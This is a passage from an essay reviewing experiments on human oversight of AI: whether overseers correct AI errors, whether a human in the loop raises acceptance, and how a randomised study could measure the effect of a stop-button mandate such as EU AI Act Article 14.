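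In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. This is encouraging for stop buttons, because a person is most likely to know better than an agent when the agent has badly malfunctioned. It also explains why oversight of an accurate system so often disappoints, because the person has few errors to correct and can often change a right answer to a wrong one.

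According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the right intentions. A stop mandate directly supplies only the first, and an overseer who lacks any of the others can still fail. The students in Zurich could change the outcome but knew little about which advice was wrong. The recruiters and bankers could also change the outcome and had been warned, but many had other priorities.

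### Whether a human overseer makes people accept AI

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The paper is conceptual, and testing its accusation would require an experiment that varies what people hear about human involvement.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment comes close to testing whether oversight changes outcomes or only confidence. When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm over another person 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100 instead of 41), although the predictions were less accurate.

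A rise of seven points from a base of 66 is an increase of about 11 per cent. By the earlier arithmetic for the critics' case, if a stop mandate increased the use of a harmful system by that much, overseers would have to prevent about a tenth of the harm to cancel the increase. That target is not very demanding for a good overseer, but the participants in this experiment made the results worse. The comparison is rough, because the participants were choosing between two equally accurate sources of advice and kept the control for themselves, whereas a patient or job applicant has to rely on someone else's control.

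In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues showed 2,143 people in Britain pairs of imaginary systems, run by other people, for issuing visas or parking permits, and asked which they preferred (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). They randomly varied each system's features, including its accuracy, its cost and how much of the decision an official made, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

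More human involvement made a system more acceptable in two of the three tasks. In the third, where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent. These effects were small compared with those of cost and accuracy, and human involvement had even less effect on whether people thought a system was fair. It also did little to make them more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm.

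This is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that people will accept almost any system as long as a human is involved. But Horvath and colleagues told participants that the algorithm was right 80, 90 or 99 per cent of the time. Real applicants are rarely told how accurate a system is, and without that figure an official's involvement may reassure them more.

The critics also say that people don't look closely at how good the oversight is. *Ties of Trust* (2025) offers some evidence for this from a tool that used a language model to analyse political speeches. People trusted the analysis more when they heard that humans had checked it, but hearing that the checkers were data journalists produced no further increase. One participant explained that even experts have political opinions, so people may have doubted that expertise makes anyone neutral about politics,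 rather than ignoring expertise in general. The result might be different in a field like medicine or engineering, with a doctor or an engineer as the checker.

Not every safeguard makes people more confident in a system. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) surveyed people's reactions to companies' algorithmic decisions and found that common safeguards such as notices and impact statements did not generally make the decisions seem more legitimate. A person's involvement may therefore reassure people in a way that paperwork doesn't, in which case a system whose overseer supervises it badly would be more misleading than one with a long technical file.

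*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind review article, finds strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that it reduces risk. It attributes this willingness to people's expectation that a human will notice mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility. Some of those expectations may be correct. If a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis can explain it and hear the patient's objections, the patient has good reason to prefer the doctor's involvement, even if the doctor never corrects an error. Trust is unwarranted only when the overseer cannot do what people expect.

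The people who use a system may be as easily reassured as those it affects. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that required human checks at certain points. Twenty-two said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. They might behave differently in regular use, but a company that buys such a tool on the assumption that its staff will check the results should find out whether they do.

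These experiments studied members of the public, but the critics' argument depends more on the lawmakers and purchasing managers who usually decide whether a company may sell an AI system or a hospital should buy one. They may be harder to reassure because they can demand test results, or easier because they need a safeguard they can point to. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a commentary on American policy, describes the human in the loop as becoming policymakers' default answer to AI in government. That shows the safeguard is popular, but not that policymakers would have restricted the same systems without it.

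### Slow decisions and fast agents

Most of these experiments test single decisions that a person has time to consider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person who approves each decision *in the loop* and one who monitors the system and steps in when necessary *on the loop*. The recruiters, bankers and students were in the loop, while someone with a stop button is usually on the loop.

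An overseer on the loop needs a signal that distinguishes harmful actions from merely unusual ones. The 1999 flight experiment resembles this job more closely than the hiring experiment does, and its result is a bad sign for overseers who rely on an imperfect alarm. But the flight experiment did not involve an agent that can take thousands of actions while the overseer is looking elsewhere.

Some researchers have begun to study workload with simulations. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* uses a simulated welfare office to model how review can turn into mere approval as cases pile up and advice arrives in compressed form. Four language models play the reviewers, so the simulation can help researchers choose what to test but cannot show how a tired caseworker behaves.

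For slow decisions, the critics therefore have reasonable evidence that overseers often fail to correct bad advice and that people accept AI more readily when a human has a role. The second effect looks modest, though, and none of the experiments measures the total harm from both. For fast agents, the critics have to infer both effects from other tasks, because none of the trust experiments told people that a system had a stop button, and none of the error-correction experiments asked a person to halt a modern software agent. Defenders also have a gap in their evidence, since they can show that a quick stop would limit the damage but not that a legal duty makes quick stops more common.

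Requiring proof before use, as Green demands, would partly answer this question by showing whether a particular overseer can do her job. It would not show whether the law reduces harm, because the law could encourage ten times as many companies to use agents even if the overseer passed every test.

### A study that could measure the effect of a mandate

A decisive study has to let organisations choose whether to use AI at all. Suppose researchers instead gave the same agent to 200 organisations and randomly added a stop button to half of them. They could measure how much harm the overseers prevented, but they could not measure the legitimation effect, where having a stop button makes organisations more willing to use AI, because the study would fix the number of agents in use.

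For example, a government could recruit 200 local councils that are considering an agent to pay their invoices. It would randomly select 100 and allow them to use the agent only if it had a stop button and a trained overseer. The other 100 could use it without that condition. Every council would decide for itself whether to buy the agent, how fast to run it and which other safeguards to keep. After a year, auditors would add up the wrong payments in all 200 councils. The result might look like this:

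| | Without the mandate | With the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Councils that use the agent | 40 | 60 |
| Average harm per council using it | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| Total harm | €400,000 | €450,000 |

Total harm rose by €50,000 under this mandate because more councils felt able to use the agent. Harm per council fell by a quarter, so the mandate would look like a success in a study of only the councils using the agent. If the number of councils using it had risen only from 40 to 50, total harm would have fallen to €375,000. The researchers should also count the staff time the agent saves, because the 20 additional councils might gain far more than €50,000 from it.

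The study would be much more useful with a third group of councils that had to pass a timed, unannounced drill before using the agent and repeat it during the year. If harm fell in this group but not in the group that needed only a button and a trained overseer, lawmakers would have a strong reason to require the drill. Asking officials and residents how safe they thought the agent was would show whether their confidence depended on the drill results or just on having an overseer.

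The auditors would have to look for harm in the same way in every council. A mandate produces more logs and reports, so councils under it might appear to have more incidents just because they record more of them. The auditors could check a random sample of payments in each council and plant the same faults in each. For safety, every group should block large irreversible payments, whatever the overseers do.

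A study of two hundred councils would be big enough to detect a reasonably large effect on frequent small losses, but not on rare disasters. If 2 per cent of organisations had a serious incident each year and a mandate halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations with the mandate and as many without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To study disasters, they would have to rely on drills and near misses, which are less convincing evidence but much more common.

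Researchers could also compare how harm changes in the EU after the AI Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027 with how it changes in countries without a stop mandate. But Article 14 will arrive together with new rules on risk management, logs and technical files, so they could not tell which rule had caused any change. Companies may also rush systems onto the market before the deadline to avoid the new requirements, which would distort a comparison of systems launched just before and just after it.

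Market surveillance authorities could avoid part of this problem by randomly choosing which deployers to visit for a stop drill in the first year. All deployers would be under the same law, so any later difference in harm between those visited and those not visited would probably come from the drills. The authorities would learn whether strictly enforcing Article 14 makes people safer than letting companies certify their own oversight. They would still need a group exempt from the mandate to learn how many companies had bought an AI system because the law made it look safe.
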